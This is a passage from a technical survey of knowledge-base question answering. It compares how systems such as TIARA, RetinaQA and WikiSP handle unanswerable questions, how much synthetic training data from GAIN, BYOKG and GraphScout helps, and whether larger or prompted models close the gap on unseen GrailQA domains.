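| Both kinds | No | 81.0 | 13.2% | 52.3 |
| Both kinds | Yes | 76.0 | 8.7% | 69.8 |

Without adaptation, TIARA answered 41% of the questions it should have declined, and RnG-KBQA answered 60%. A few of these answers were correct in the original KB, but a lenient score that accepts them is only 6.4 points higher for TIARA and 6.8 for RnG-KBQA.

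Training on unanswerable questions is the better of the two remedies. It cuts TIARA's unwanted answers by two thirds and lowers F1 on answerable questions by 1.8 points. Adding the threshold removes another 4.5 percentage points of unwanted answers but lowers F1 by a further 5 points. With a third of the questions unanswerable, the threshold prevents about 15 unwanted answers per 1,000 questions but loses roughly 33 correct ones. This calculation leaves out the wrong answers to answerable questions that the threshold presumably also blocks. Still, the threshold makes sense mainly where a false answer does much more harm than a missing one.

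TIARA's EM on unanswerable questions is much lower than its F1 because it often abstains for the wrong reason. For example, it may output NK when the KB has the right relation and only lacks a fact, or it may write a wrong query that happens to return nothing. The user sees no difference at first, but the wrong query can return a false answer once someone adds more facts. A maintainer who sees the incorrect NK may also look for a gap in the schema that isn't there.

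### Why partly familiar questions are harder

The i.i.d. and zero-shot levels mean something slightly different for unanswerable questions. At the i.i.d. level, every item missing from the KB was also a missing item in the unanswerable training questions. At the zero-shot level, at least one was not. The best model, TIARA with both adaptations, reached an EM of 78.7 at the i.i.d. level and 62.0 at the zero-shot level. It gave an answer to 5.5% of the unanswerable questions at the i.i.d. level and 11.5% at the zero-shot level, so the rate of unwanted answers more than doubled when the gaps in the KB were unfamiliar.

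Patidar and colleagues then divided the zero-shot questions into partly unfamiliar ones, which contain at least one schema item that occurs in answerable training questions, and wholly unfamiliar ones, which contain none.

| Model, with both adaptations | EM, wholly unfamiliar | EM, partly unfamiliar | Got an answer, wholly unfamiliar | Got an answer, partly unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 86.7 | 71.0 | 10.3% | 16.9% |
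| TIARA | 72.4 | 64.0 | 9.4% | 18.0% |

A question with some familiar parts is harder for a model to reject than a wholly unfamiliar one. Patidar and colleagues attribute this to training, where the familiar parts came with an answer. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions about who wrote a paper, and a user asks where a paper's author works. If the KB has no relation for workplaces, the model still recognises half of the question and may build a query around it. When nothing in the question resembles an answerable one, the model's scores are lower and it abstains more easily. Complexity may also contribute, because a partly unfamiliar question needs at least two schema items, while a wholly unfamiliar one may need only one.

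Partly unfamiliar questions are probably common in real use, since people tend to ask about a familiar subject and add a detail that the KB doesn't cover. GrailQAbility leaves out some other kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with a false premise. For example, "C. Manning works at which European University?" has a false premise if he works at Stanford.

### Better queries, but not always fewer false answers

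RetinaQA, which Faldu and colleagues designed for this task, finds candidate queries in two ways. It follows paths from the linked entities, as earlier systems do. It also uses a T5 model to write the outline of a logical form without any names, then fills in the outline with retrieved classes and relations. This second method does not use the stored facts, so it can produce the correct query even when a fact is missing. A ranking model scores every complete candidate, and the system outputs NK if the highest score is below a threshold.

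Faldu and colleagues compared RetinaQA with TIARA, training both on both kinds of question and using thresholds. These are the results for unanswerable questions:

| | TIARA | RetinaQA |
|---|---|---|
| EM, i.i.d. | 77.8 | 89.9 |
| Got an answer, i.i.d. | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| EM, zero-shot | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Got an answer, zero-shot | 12.1% | 11.7% |

At the zero-shot level, RetinaQA's EM is 18 points higher than TIARA's, but it answers almost as many questions that it should decline as TIARA does. The improvement is mostly in abstaining for the right reason. For example, when facts are missing, RetinaQA writes the correct query 76% of the time, compared with 53% for TIARA.

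RetinaQA has a clearer advantage when a developer has no unanswerable questions to train on. When trained only on answerable questions and given a threshold, it answered 13% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17% for Pangu and 33% for TIARA. RetinaQA and Pangu both rank candidate queries, while TIARA generates its query. Faldu and colleagues argue that ranking gives better-calibrated scores, meaning they separate good queries from bad ones more reliably. The results fit this explanation, although the three systems also differ in other ways.

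Even RetinaQA's scores are least reliable under distribution shift. Its confidence threshold failed to catch 14% of the questions with a missing schema item, and 90% of these failures were at the zero-shot level. A threshold tuned on familiar questions can therefore seem safer than it is in a new domain.

*Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* presents FUn-FuSIC, which also deals with a change of dataset. It keeps FuSIC-KBQA's combination of a retriever and GPT-4, but treats an empty result only as a warning. It also checks for errors in the query's syntax and use of the schema, and for other suspicious results. Another check translates the query back into an ordinary question and has a model judge whether that question and the user's mean the same thing. This can catch a valid query that uses the wrong relation.

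If no query passes every check after four rounds, the system compares the answers from the queries that passed some of the checks. It gives an answer only if enough of these queries return the same one, and otherwise abstains.

In a small test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer rose from 10% to 52% without the back-translation check, and F1 on answerable questions fell from 57.0 to 47.7. A manual review of about 100 cases found the check correct 93.6% of the time.

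On the full test of transfer from WebQSP to GrailQAbility, FUn-FuSIC answered 20.0% of the unanswerable questions. A simpler version without the repeated checks answered about as many (19.6%), but its queries were less accurate. RetinaQA answered only 15.2%, but this lower rate means little because it also did poorly on answerable questions, where its F1 was 28.7, compared with 67.1 for FUn-FuSIC.

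Allowing for unanswerable questions also lowers F1 when every question has an answer. On GrailQA's technical domains, the simpler system's F1 fell from 70.8 to 62.6 without the assumption that all the questions were answerable, while FUn-FuSIC's fell only from 73.6 to 71.2. These figures come from single runs with a GPT-4 model from 2023, so they may not hold exactly for current models.

### Backing up the query with a guess

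Xu and colleagues wanted to give users something useful even when a query fails. Their model, WikiSP, is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that writes SPARQL for Wikidata using readable relation names. If the query returns nothing, the system shows GPT-3's answer and labels it as a guess. Otherwise, it shows the result with the query, and a user who sees that the query is wrong can reject the result and get the guess instead.

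Xu and colleagues report that WikiSP gives verifiable answers to 76% of the questions in WikiWebQuestions. This figure is its accuracy on the 454 development questions (75.6%); its test-set accuracy is 65.5%. GPT-3 alone answered 66.4% of the development questions correctly, 26.5% incompletely and 7.1% wrongly. On the 24.4% of development questions that WikiSP failed, GPT-3's guesses were correct for 15.2% of the whole development set, incomplete for 5.5% and wrong for 3.7%. Xu and colleagues therefore put the combined system's error rate at about 4%.

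The 4% is a best case because it assumes that users reject every wrong answer WikiSP gives. The researchers identified the 76% by comparing WikiSP's answers with the reference answers. A system in use doesn't have reference answers, so WikiSP can detect an empty result but not a wrong one. In one example, WikiSP looked up where the film *A Bronx Tale* was shot instead of where its story takes place. A user who sees "filming location" next to the answer may well notice the mistake. The mistake is harder to spot in WikiSP's answer to "what did martin luther king jr do in his life?", which gave his occupation when the reference answer was the movement he belonged to.

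Xu and colleagues found that 19 of WikiSP's 111 failures used a wrong relation and 6 did not restrict the results to the right class. For example, a query for the countries around Egypt also returned neighbours that are not countries. These 25 questions make up 5.5% of the development set. If most of them returned an answer, they alone could double the stated error rate. However, the researchers considered 18% of the 111 failures acceptable.

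The share of verifiable answers also depends on how well the training data matches the questions. The 50 questions in QALD-7 are more complex, and the set has only 100 training examples of its own. WikiSP answered 38% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 guessed wrong on another 12%. Both models are now old, and a current model would guess better, but that would not help users notice a wrong query.

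### Should a system guess when a fact is missing?

Recent studies of incomplete KBs disagree on what a system should do when a fact is missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer from a supplied set of facts, including some that explore these facts step by step. In their main test, they removed up to 30% of the facts for each of 1,050 questions, either at random or by position. Removing facts close to the answer hurt performance most. Removing facts that involved the question's entity but not the answer often made no difference and sometimes helped.

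One test kept the original reference answer even after the fact supporting it was removed. Under this rule, a system that recalls the answer from memory gets full credit, and one that reports that it has no evidence gets none. GrailQAbility's regular score does the opposite. Both approaches are reasonable, but a system that counts as "robust to missing facts" in one test may count as hallucinating in the other.

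Another option is to have a model fill in the missing facts and then look for evidence before using them. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) found no supporting passage in the text collection for 76% to 96% of the facts that a system had restored correctly. An exhaustive search found support for only 4% to 14% of those. A rule that accepts only supported facts would therefore reject most of the correct ones, while a looser rule would let in facts that nobody can check. The paper treats this as a choice between accepting that risk and abstaining.

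*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* proposes removing a candidate answer only if the KB contradicts a condition in the question, and scoring the remaining candidates by how many conditions the KB supports. For example, if the question asks for a physicist born in Warsaw, a physicist with no recorded birthplace would stay on the list with a lower score. The score shows the user how much of the answer the KB confirms, but it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

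The system also has to make its uncertainty clear. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether language models decline unanswerable questions, counts a response as an abstention only if it expresses uncertainty or a lack of knowledge, or points out a problem with the question. An empty list would not clearly meet this standard, but "The KB has no record of this" would, and it would also keep users from concluding that the answer is "none".

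## How far does synthetic training data close the gap?

One remedy for a model that fails on relations missing from its training questions is to have a program write questions about them. Shu and Yu tested this with GAIN (Graph seArch and questIon generatioN), which adds machine-written questions from all over Freebase to a model's training data. GAIN removed about 40% of one model's errors in matching questions to unseen relations. But it raised TIARA's F1 on GrailQA's new domains by only 2.5 points and made almost no difference on WebQSP.

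### How GAIN writes its questions

GAIN has four steps:

1. A program samples logical forms or single facts from any domain in the KB. For a logical form, it searches the graph at random for a query template, fills the open slots with entities or values, and sometimes adds a function such as COUNT or ARGMAX. It then runs the query and discards it if the result is empty or a count of zero.
2. Shu and Yu train a question generator, a T5-base model, on existing KBQA datasets. The generator learns the reverse of the usual task, which is to turn a logical form or a fact into a question.
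3. The generator puts the sampled logical forms and facts into words.
4. The KBQA model trains on these synthetic pairs first, then on the human-written questions of the target dataset. In TIARA, both the retriever and the logical-form generator go through both rounds.

For example, the program sampled this logical form:

`(AND food.beer (LE food.beer.original_gravity 1.067))`

The generator turned it into "which beer has an original gravity less than or equal to 1.067?"

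Shu and Yu generated 127,329 questions from logical forms, covering 12,942 relations. That is about three and a half times as many relations as GrailQA and twice as many as Freebase Commons, because GAIN also samples domains outside Commons. They generated another 162,557 questions from single facts, covering 7,349 relations. Most of the questions are simple. Of those from logical forms, 62% have one relation, the rest have two, and 90% use no function.

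### Large gains on some tests, almost none on WebQSP

The table compares each base model with and without GAIN. For SimpleQuestions-Balance, the model is BERT-base and the score is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the model ranks the right relation first. For the other datasets, the model is TIARA with T5-base and the score is F1. The last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that GAIN closed.

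| Test | Without GAIN | With GAIN | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions-Balance, unseen relations | 81.5 | 89.1 | 41% |
| SimpleQuestions-Balance, seen relations | 85.8 | 87.8 | 14% |
| GraphQuestions | 41.2 | 49.5 | 14% |
| GrailQA, compositional | 76.5 | 79.6 | 13% |
| GrailQA, zero-shot | 73.9 | 76.4 | 10% |
| GrailQA, i.i.d. | 90.6 | 91.0 | 4% |
| WebQSP, without fine-tuning | 28.5 | 29.1 | 1% |

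On GrailQA, GAIN narrowed the gap between the i.i.d. and zero-shot levels by about an eighth, from 16.7 points to 14.6. The zero-shot gain seems reliable, since it was also 2.5 points on the validation set. The compositional gain is less certain because it was 3.1 points on the test set but only 0.7 on the validation set.

GAIN's synthetic questions apparently help TIARA learn how to build queries, as well as supplying schema names missing from its original training data. TIARA improved even at the compositional level, where it had already trained on every schema item. On validation questions that ask for the largest or smallest of something, its EM rose from 58.7 to 69.9, although only 3,119 synthetic questions are of this kind.

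SimpleQuestions-Balance shows the largest effect, and the model ends up slightly better on unseen relations than on seen ones. This test suits GAIN well because each question needs only one relation, and its wording overlaps with the relation's name more than in the other datasets. The synthetic questions from single facts also cover more relations than the entire Freebase subset that SimpleQuestions draws on, so most of the "unseen" relations probably have synthetic examples.

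The gain on GraphQuestions came with better retrieval. With GAIN, TIARA's retriever found 74.3% of the needed relations, up from 67.1%, whereas its recall at GrailQA's zero-shot level rose by only 1.1 points. GraphQuestions also has a small training set, so almost any extra data might help. If the question generator was trained on GrailQA, some of the gain may also come indirectly from the questions GrailQA's crowd workers wrote. Patidar and colleagues' TIARA reached 52.8 on a sample of GraphQuestions after training on GrailQA alone, so training directly on GrailQA's real questions may work just as well.

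### Missing relations, missing wording or the wrong queries?

The WebQSP result probably arises because synthetic data supplies missing schema items but not the wording of real users. GAIN's generator was trained on existing datasets, which Shu and Yu acknowledge influence its style, so it has no way of learning how people type questions into Google.

In *FlexKBQA*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that separates the effect of wording from that of the choice of queries. They trained RnG-KBQA's ranking model on about 1,000 examples of three kinds and tested it on WebQSP. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the synthetic questions.

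| Training examples | F1 on WebQSP |
|---|---|
| Real queries with real questions | 68.2 |
| Real queries with synthetic questions | 56.3 |
| Synthetic queries with synthetic questions | 35.5 |

Replacing people's wording lowered the score by 11.9 points. Replacing the queries as well lowered it by another 20.8, nearly two thirds of the total loss. Wording therefore explains only part of the loss, and the choice of queries seems to matter more.

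Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing relations. WebQSP's test questions mostly use the same relations as its training questions, and a random sample of 1,000 queries from Freebase will miss many of them. That can't be the main problem for GAIN, whose sample is over a hundred times larger. But a random sample of any size doesn't show which relations people tend to ask about, or which query WebQSP's annotators chose for a vague question. For example, WebQSP pairs "who founded the new democratic party?" with a query that returns the party's politicians, so a program that samples this query and describes it accurately would never write that question.

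The queries also differ in form. WebQSP's query for "where is university of auburn?" is `(JOIN (R location.location.containedby) [Auburn University])`, with no class for the answer. Shu and Yu's printed examples of GAIN's output all include a class, as GrailQA's logical forms do. Training on GAIN's output may therefore make a model even more likely to include a class, which lowers its score on WebQSP.

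Wording could still matter more for GAIN than it did in this experiment. GPT-3.5-turbo was prompted with real WebQSP questions and their queries, so it could imitate the style of those questions, while GAIN's generator had to rely on what it had learned from other datasets.

Li and colleagues also tried to add real users' wording to the training data without paying for annotation. A model trained on synthetic data predicts queries for unlabelled questions from users. A program then discards queries that fail to run, return nothing, use relations with little similarity to the question, or give a different answer from the one a language model gives from memory. A new model trains on the synthetic data and the remaining predictions, and the cycle repeats until the scores level off after about six rounds.

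With 100 annotated WebQSP examples, synthetic data alone gave an F1 of 51.1, and this self-training raised it to 58.2. RnG-KBQA reached 75.6 with the full training set. On GrailQA, with 25 annotated examples, the results by level were:

| | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 61.8 | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| With self-training | 75.3 | 64.1 | 66.4 |

Every level improved, but the i.i.d. level improved most, so the gap between the i.i.d. and zero-shot levels roughly doubled, from 4.5 points to 8.9. The "user questions" were GrailQA's own training questions without their queries, and they are weighted towards the domains in that training set. They also match the i.i.d. test questions about as closely as possible, so the gains should be smaller for a service whose users' questions change over time.

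### Are the held-out domains still unseen?

Shu and Yu count 759 domains in GAIN's logical forms. These domains almost certainly include the ones that Gu and colleagues held out of GrailQA's training set, and Shu and Yu do not report removing them.

If the synthetic questions count as training data, many of GrailQA's zero-shot questions probably no longer contain an unseen schema item. In that case, TIARA's zero-shot score of 76.4 measures its performance on domains without handwritten training questions, and is weak evidence of how it would perform on domains entirely absent from its training data.

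The score may still be the relevant one for a company with its own KB, because the company can sample that KB whenever it likes. But the score doesn't predict how the model will perform on relations added after training. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) stores a query with each synthetic question, so a program can rerun the queries and update the answers when the KB changes. New relations would still need new questions and more training.

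*Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) shows how this kind of overlap can inflate results. Linjordet and Balog examined a dataset of almost 900,000 questions about DBpedia that a program generated by filling templates with different entities. A random split puts questions from the same template into both the training and the test set. Their models' scores fell when they instead kept whole templates out of training. The models could still handle some questions from new templates, and slightly more as the training data grew.

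The problem is milder for GAIN because people wrote the test questions, so a model can't have memorized their wording. But it may have trained on a test question's logical form with a different entity filled in. *Bring Your Own KG* (2023), which also samples Freebase at random, indicates how often this could happen. A sample of 10,000 queries contained 77% of the relations in GrailQA's validation set but only 14% of its logical-form patterns, compared with 82% and 71% for GrailQA's own training set. GAIN's larger sample presumably covers more of the relations and patterns.

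Rerunning GAIN without the held-out domains would show how much the overlap matters. If zero-shot F1 still rose by about 2 points, the model would have become better at matching questions to new relations. If the improvement disappeared, GAIN would only have turned unseen relations into seen ones.

GAIN's synthetic data covers far more relations than GrailQA's training set, yet TIARA's zero-shot F1 is still 14.6 points below its i.i.d. score. This casts doubt on Li and colleagues' expectation that synthetic data with wide enough coverage could eliminate unfamiliar questions. Part of the remaining gap arises because the i.i.d. test questions closely resemble the training questions, an advantage that synthetic data can't easily reproduce for new domains.

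### Errors and gaps in the synthetic questions

A synthetic question that does not match its query teaches the model a false link between a phrase and a relation. Shu and Yu compared their generator's questions with those people had written for the same logical forms. The BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 on GrailQA and 0.18 on GraphQuestions. A low score can reflect either a valid rewording or a change in meaning, so the share of faulty questions is unknown.

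Synthetic questions can be unnatural even when they are correct. One question generated by GAIN asks which "manufactured drug form has part fda otc monograph part 348" and is smaller than 10.0, without giving a unit. Shu and Yu acknowledge that their synthetic questions are less varied and less natural than human ones.

They also find logical forms with three or more relations hard to put into words, and GAIN's sample contains none. On GrailQA's validation set, TIARA with GAIN has an F1 of 87.2 for logical forms with one relation, 78.0 for two and 49.8 for three. For those with three, GAIN raises F1 by only 1.3 points, although it raises EM by almost 10.

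A second model can check synthetic questions before they are used for training. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) uses GPT-4o to turn queries into questions and trains a verifier to score whether each question matches its query. GPT-4o-mini translated 43% of the test questions into queries correctly with a few examples in its prompt, and 88% after fine-tuning on synthetic pairs. It reached 89% when fine-tuned on 500 pairs that had passed the verifier. The one-point gain suggests that GPT-4o made few mistakes or that its mistakes did little harm. The jump from 43% to 88% would be less impressive if the test questions shared templates with the training pairs.

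### Exploring a KB without human examples

GAIN needs thousands of human-written questions to train its generator. *Bring Your Own KG* presents BYOKG, a system for KBs that have no annotated questions. A program builds each query by starting from a random class, adding reachable relations and classes, optionally applying a function, and filling in entities for which the query returns an answer. It stores at most five queries per pattern to keep the sample varied. A language model then writes a question for each query, using descriptions of its schema items.

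Without examples to imitate, the language model often wrote questions that did not fit the query. BYOKG reduces these errors in two ways. It breaks a complex query into simpler ones and has the model word them in order, from the innermost part outwards. It also has the model write several questions and keeps the one from which the model could best recover the original query. If x is the query and y a candidate question, it chooses

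y* = argmax over y of log P(x | y) / |x|,

where |x| is the length of the query. In human evaluations, the first technique raised the accuracy of the questions by 17.5 percentage points and the second by 22.5.

BYOKG doesn't fine-tune a model on these questions. For each new question, it retrieves similar explored ones as examples and builds the query step by step, while a language model scores the candidates. (The related system *TARGA* (2024) also pairs generated queries with questions and uses them as examples in the prompt, without any annotation.) These are BYOKG's F1 scores on GrailQA's test set with MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model:

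| Examples to retrieve from | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 16.3 | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 explored questions | 48.9 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| 10,000 GrailQA training questions | 58.3 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 46.6 |

Overall, the explored questions helped as much as the same number of human-written ones. They helped less on familiar questions and more on new domains, so the gap between the i.i.d. and zero-shot levels was only 2 points, compared with 16 for the human-written examples. But BYOKG's zero-shot score was over 30 points below that of Pangu, which scored 78.5 after fine-tuning on all of GrailQA's training data. A small gap between the levels doesn't imply high accuracy, because a system can close it by having no advantage on familiar questions.

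With GPT-3.5 in place of MPT-7B, BYOKG outperformed Pangu at the zero-shot level, by 81.0 to 73.9. However, this test used only 300 validation questions across all levels, and something about it favoured BYOKG. Even with MPT-7B, BYOKG scored 69.1 at the zero-shot level there, 22 points more than on the test set, while other models scored only 4 to 7 points more on the validation domains. The lead over Pangu may therefore not hold on the test set.

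BYOKG also worked on a materials-science KB, where explored questions raised F1 from 15.9 to 62.3. The 100 test questions came from randomly sampled queries, much like the explored ones, so the result doesn't show how BYOKG would handle real questions from materials scientists. The system also needs a readable description of each class and relation, which somebody has to write if the KB lacks them.

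### Training a small model on questions from a larger one

BYOKG's explorer moves at random, whereas *GraphScout* (Ying, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to direct the exploration. The model, DeepSeek-Chat, receives a starting entity and a goal that specifies the answer type, the general form of the question and its difficulty. It explores the graph with up to ten tool calls, then writes a question and answer and records the entities it used as evidence.

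A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learns to answer these questions by exploring the graph itself. Training rewards it according to its answer's F1 score and c, the share of the recorded evidence that it came across:

reward = F1 if F1 ≥ δ, and min(F1 + c, δ) otherwise.

The threshold δ prevents a model that finds the right part of the graph but answers poorly from scoring higher than one that answers well. An answer in the wrong format scores zero.

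Ying and colleagues tested the model on GRBench, which has 1,740 questions about graphs in five domains. The last column gives the best result from methods that use larger models without fine-tuning them. All scores are F1.

| Domain | Qwen3-4B before training | After training | Best method without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 21.7 | 85.5 | 48.4 |
| Literature | 14.8 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
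| Academic | 22.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| E-commerce | 25.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 |
| Legal | 22.6 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

Synthetic questions about randomly sampled parts of the graph provide most of the improvement, even without a model exploring the graph. When Ying and colleagues had a language model write such questions, F1 rose to 70.5 on healthcare and 57.1 on literature, achieving about 76% and 85% of the full gain. Guided exploration added the remaining 15 and 7.5 points.

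Ying and colleagues kept the evidence entities in the training questions separate from those in the test questions, so the model could not memorize facts about the test entities. The two sets can still share relations, as with GAIN, so the cross-domain test is closer to the zero-shot level. For that test, they trained the model on one domain and tested it on all five, and they report only mild losses on the new domains. In most cases the model also did substantially better than the step-by-step method GraphCoT did with the much larger Qwen-Max. In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train an agent partly on random walks and likewise report better results on unfamiliar reasoning paths in GrailQA.

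GraphScout's model probably transfers well because it learns how to search a graph and can look up the names it needs. It also has far fewer names to choose from than a model for Freebase. The healthcare graph, which Ying and colleagues describe as highly complex, has 11 entity types and 24 relation types, whereas Freebase Commons has thousands of each. The five domains also belong to one benchmark, so the test changes the subject and the schema but not the source of the questions. GAIN failed on WebQSP, where the source did change.

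## Do larger models close the gap?

Making a fine-tuned model larger adds little to its accuracy on new domains. When Shu and Yu replaced T5-base with T5-3B, which has about 14 times as many parameters, the zero-shot F1 of TIARA with GAIN rose by 1.4 points. The large models of 2026, when prompted instead of fine-tuned, do better on GrailQA's "new" domains than on its "familiar" questions. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset still beats them at every level.

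### Size under fine-tuning

The table shows F1 on GrailQA's test set for two systems at several sizes. Pangu, which scores candidate queries, also has a version that prompts Codex, a large OpenAI model for writing code.

| System | Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA with GAIN | T5-base | 91.0 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| TIARA with GAIN | T5-3B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Pangu | BERT-base | 87.1 | 81.2 | 76.1 |
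| Pangu | T5-large | 87.3 | 82.2 | 78.4 |
| Pangu | T5-3B | 88.8 | 81.5 | 78.5 |
| Pangu | Codex, prompted | 73.7 | 64.9 | 61.1 |

Using a larger T5 reduced TIARA's gap between the i.i.d. and zero-shot levels from 14.6 points to 13.4. Even this small reduction may depend on the choice of domains, because the zero-shot gain on the validation set was only 0.2 points. Pangu's zero-shot score rose by 0.1 points when T5-3B replaced T5-large. On WebQSP, without fine-tuning, TIARA scored 29.8 with the larger T5 and 29.1 with the smaller one.

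TIARA's design partly explains this, because a larger T5 still depends on the retriever for unfamiliar names.

GraphQuestions is the exception, with a gain of 3.5 points, but the method made a bigger difference there than model size. Pangu scored 62.2 with T5-3B, 9 points more than TIARA with GAIN did on the same model.

The last row of the table shows that a larger model couldn't make up for the lack of fine-tuning at the time. Pangu scored 15 points lower at the zero-shot level with Codex than with a fine-tuned BERT-base, a far smaller model. Shu and Yu concluded that large models had not yet proved superior in this task, given what they cost to run.

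### Forty examples instead of a training set

KB-Binder, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) presented in *Few-shot In-context Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, was an early attempt to do without fine-tuning. It works in three steps:

1. Codex reads 40 solved GrailQA questions and drafts a logical form for a new one. The examples give the names of entities instead of Freebase's codes for them.
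2. A program matches the draft to the KB. For example, Codex might write medicine.manufactured_drug.shape when the real relation is medicine.manufactured_drug_form.shape. The program looks for similar names, but only among relations within two steps of the linked entity.
3. The database runs the resulting queries. In the main version, Codex writes six drafts and the system returns the most common answer.

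With the same 40 random examples for every question, KB-Binder reached an F1 of 56.0 on the test set, close to the 58.0 Ranking reached after training on 44,337 questions. It scored almost the same at each level, with 57.4 for i.i.d. questions, 56.6 for compositional and 55.1 for zero-shot. Li and colleagues point out that the i.i.d. questions are hardly i.i.d. for a model with only 40 examples.

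Codex then received the 40 training questions most similar to each test question. Its i.i.d. score rose to 77.4 and its compositional score to 58.3, but its zero-shot score fell to 49.9. The difference between the i.i.d. and zero-shot scores grew from 2 points to 27, although the model's weights were the same.

The other datasets fit this pattern. On WebQSP, where almost all test questions use familiar schema items, similar examples raised F1 from 53.2 to 74.4. On GraphQuestions, where almost none do, F1 fell from 39.5 to 38.7.

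In *Code-Style In-Context Learning for Knowledge-Based Question Answering*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the GrailQA test with GPT-3.5-turbo. They used the validation set and one draft per question, and added their own system, KB-Coder. The table compares their F1 scores with those of Shu and Yu, who used the same model with five similar examples and a trained retriever.

| System with GPT-3.5-turbo | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
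|---|---|---|---|
| KB-Binder, fixed examples | 43.3 | 36.6 | 44.0 |
| KB-Binder, similar examples | 79.7 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| KB-Coder, fixed examples | 45.5 | 38.6 | 47.3 |
| KB-Coder, similar examples | 80.2 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| Shu and Yu's prompt | 85.5 | 64.6 | 74.4 |

Similar examples again raised the i.i.d. score far more than the other scores, by 36 points for KB-Binder. Later papers also report the 43.3 and 44.0 in the first row, and one attributes them to Codex. These figures are not directly comparable with the 77.4 and 49.9 from the original KB-Binder tests, because the model, the question set and the number of drafts differ.

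KB-Coder has the model write a logical form as a series of Python function calls, which is closer to the code in its training data. This cut the share of malformed logical forms from 20% to 3% with fixed examples, but overall F1 rose only from 42.2 to 44.9, so syntax was not the main obstacle.

KB-Coder also shows the model the name of one relation that resembles the question. When Nie and colleagues removed this hint, F1 fell sharply at the zero-shot level and barely changed at the other two. This suggests that the model mainly lacked the names of unfamiliar relations. Showing more than one relation didn't help.

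The prompt with a trained retriever has by far the best zero-shot score in the table, but it doesn't remove the gap. On the test set, it scored 85.3 at the i.i.d. level, 66.3 at the compositional level and 67.2 at the zero-shot level. The 18-point drop from i.i.d. to zero-shot is slightly larger than TIARA's. This is unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 copied most of its queries from what the retriever supplied.

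### Why the 2026 models do best on "unseen" domains

Sun and colleagues compared four large models from early 2026 with GAPD, their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the large models and gave all four the same tools for querying the KB. These are the F1 scores on GrailQA's validation questions:

| Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
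| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| GAPD (8B, trained on GrailQA) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.5 |

All four prompted models score highest at the zero-shot level, 8 to 15 points above the i.i.d. level. The levels describe how a question relates to GrailQA's training set, but the researchers did not fine-tune these models on that set, so a question about a "held-out" domain is no newer to them than any other. The differences between the levels therefore mostly reflect how hard the questions are.

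The fine-tuned models' scores suggest that zero-shot questions are easier in the validation set than in the test set. KB-Binder's scores with fixed examples also suggest this, since they are nearly level on the test set. The 2026 models might therefore show a smaller reversal on the test set, or none.

If the validation set's zero-shot questions are easier for models without GrailQA training, then TIARA's older result, a drop of 10.5 points on that set, understates how much it depends on its training data, because the drop would be larger without the difference in difficulty.

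However, Sun and colleagues tested the prompted models on only 200 GrailQA questions to limit costs. Three of the models' scores exactly match a split of 50 i.i.d., 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions. With samples of this size, the 13.3-point difference between Claude's i.i.d. and zero-shot scores has a standard error of up to 7.5 points. The agreement between the four models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions.

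### Smaller prompted models show the same reversal

If model size caused the reversal, small models should not show it. *CoG* (2026) lets us check this with ToG and PoG, two methods in which a prompted model explores the KB step by step. The last row is from *PPoGA* (Jeon, Cho and Shu, 2026). The scores are Hits@1, the share of questions the model answers correctly.

| Method | Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
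|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.8 | 47.0 | 68.9 |
| ToG | GPT-3.5 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 72.7 |
| ToG | GPT-4 | 79.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 |
| PoG | Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.9 | 51.5 | 75.4 |
| PoG | GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 81.7 |
| PPoGA | GPT-3.5 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 82.3 |

Even a 7-billion-parameter model does better at the zero-shot level than at the i.i.d. level. Replacing it with GPT-4 raises ToG's scores by 18 to 20 points at every level, so the benefit of a more capable model isn't specific to new domains. The method matters too, since PoG with the 7B model beats ToG with GPT-3.5 at the zero-shot level.

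GPT-3.5 appears in both this table and the earlier one. It does much better at the i.i.d. level than at the zero-shot level when its prompt includes similar training questions, but better at the zero-shot level when it explores the KB instead. The measures and question samples differ, but the reversal is hard to attribute to the model itself.

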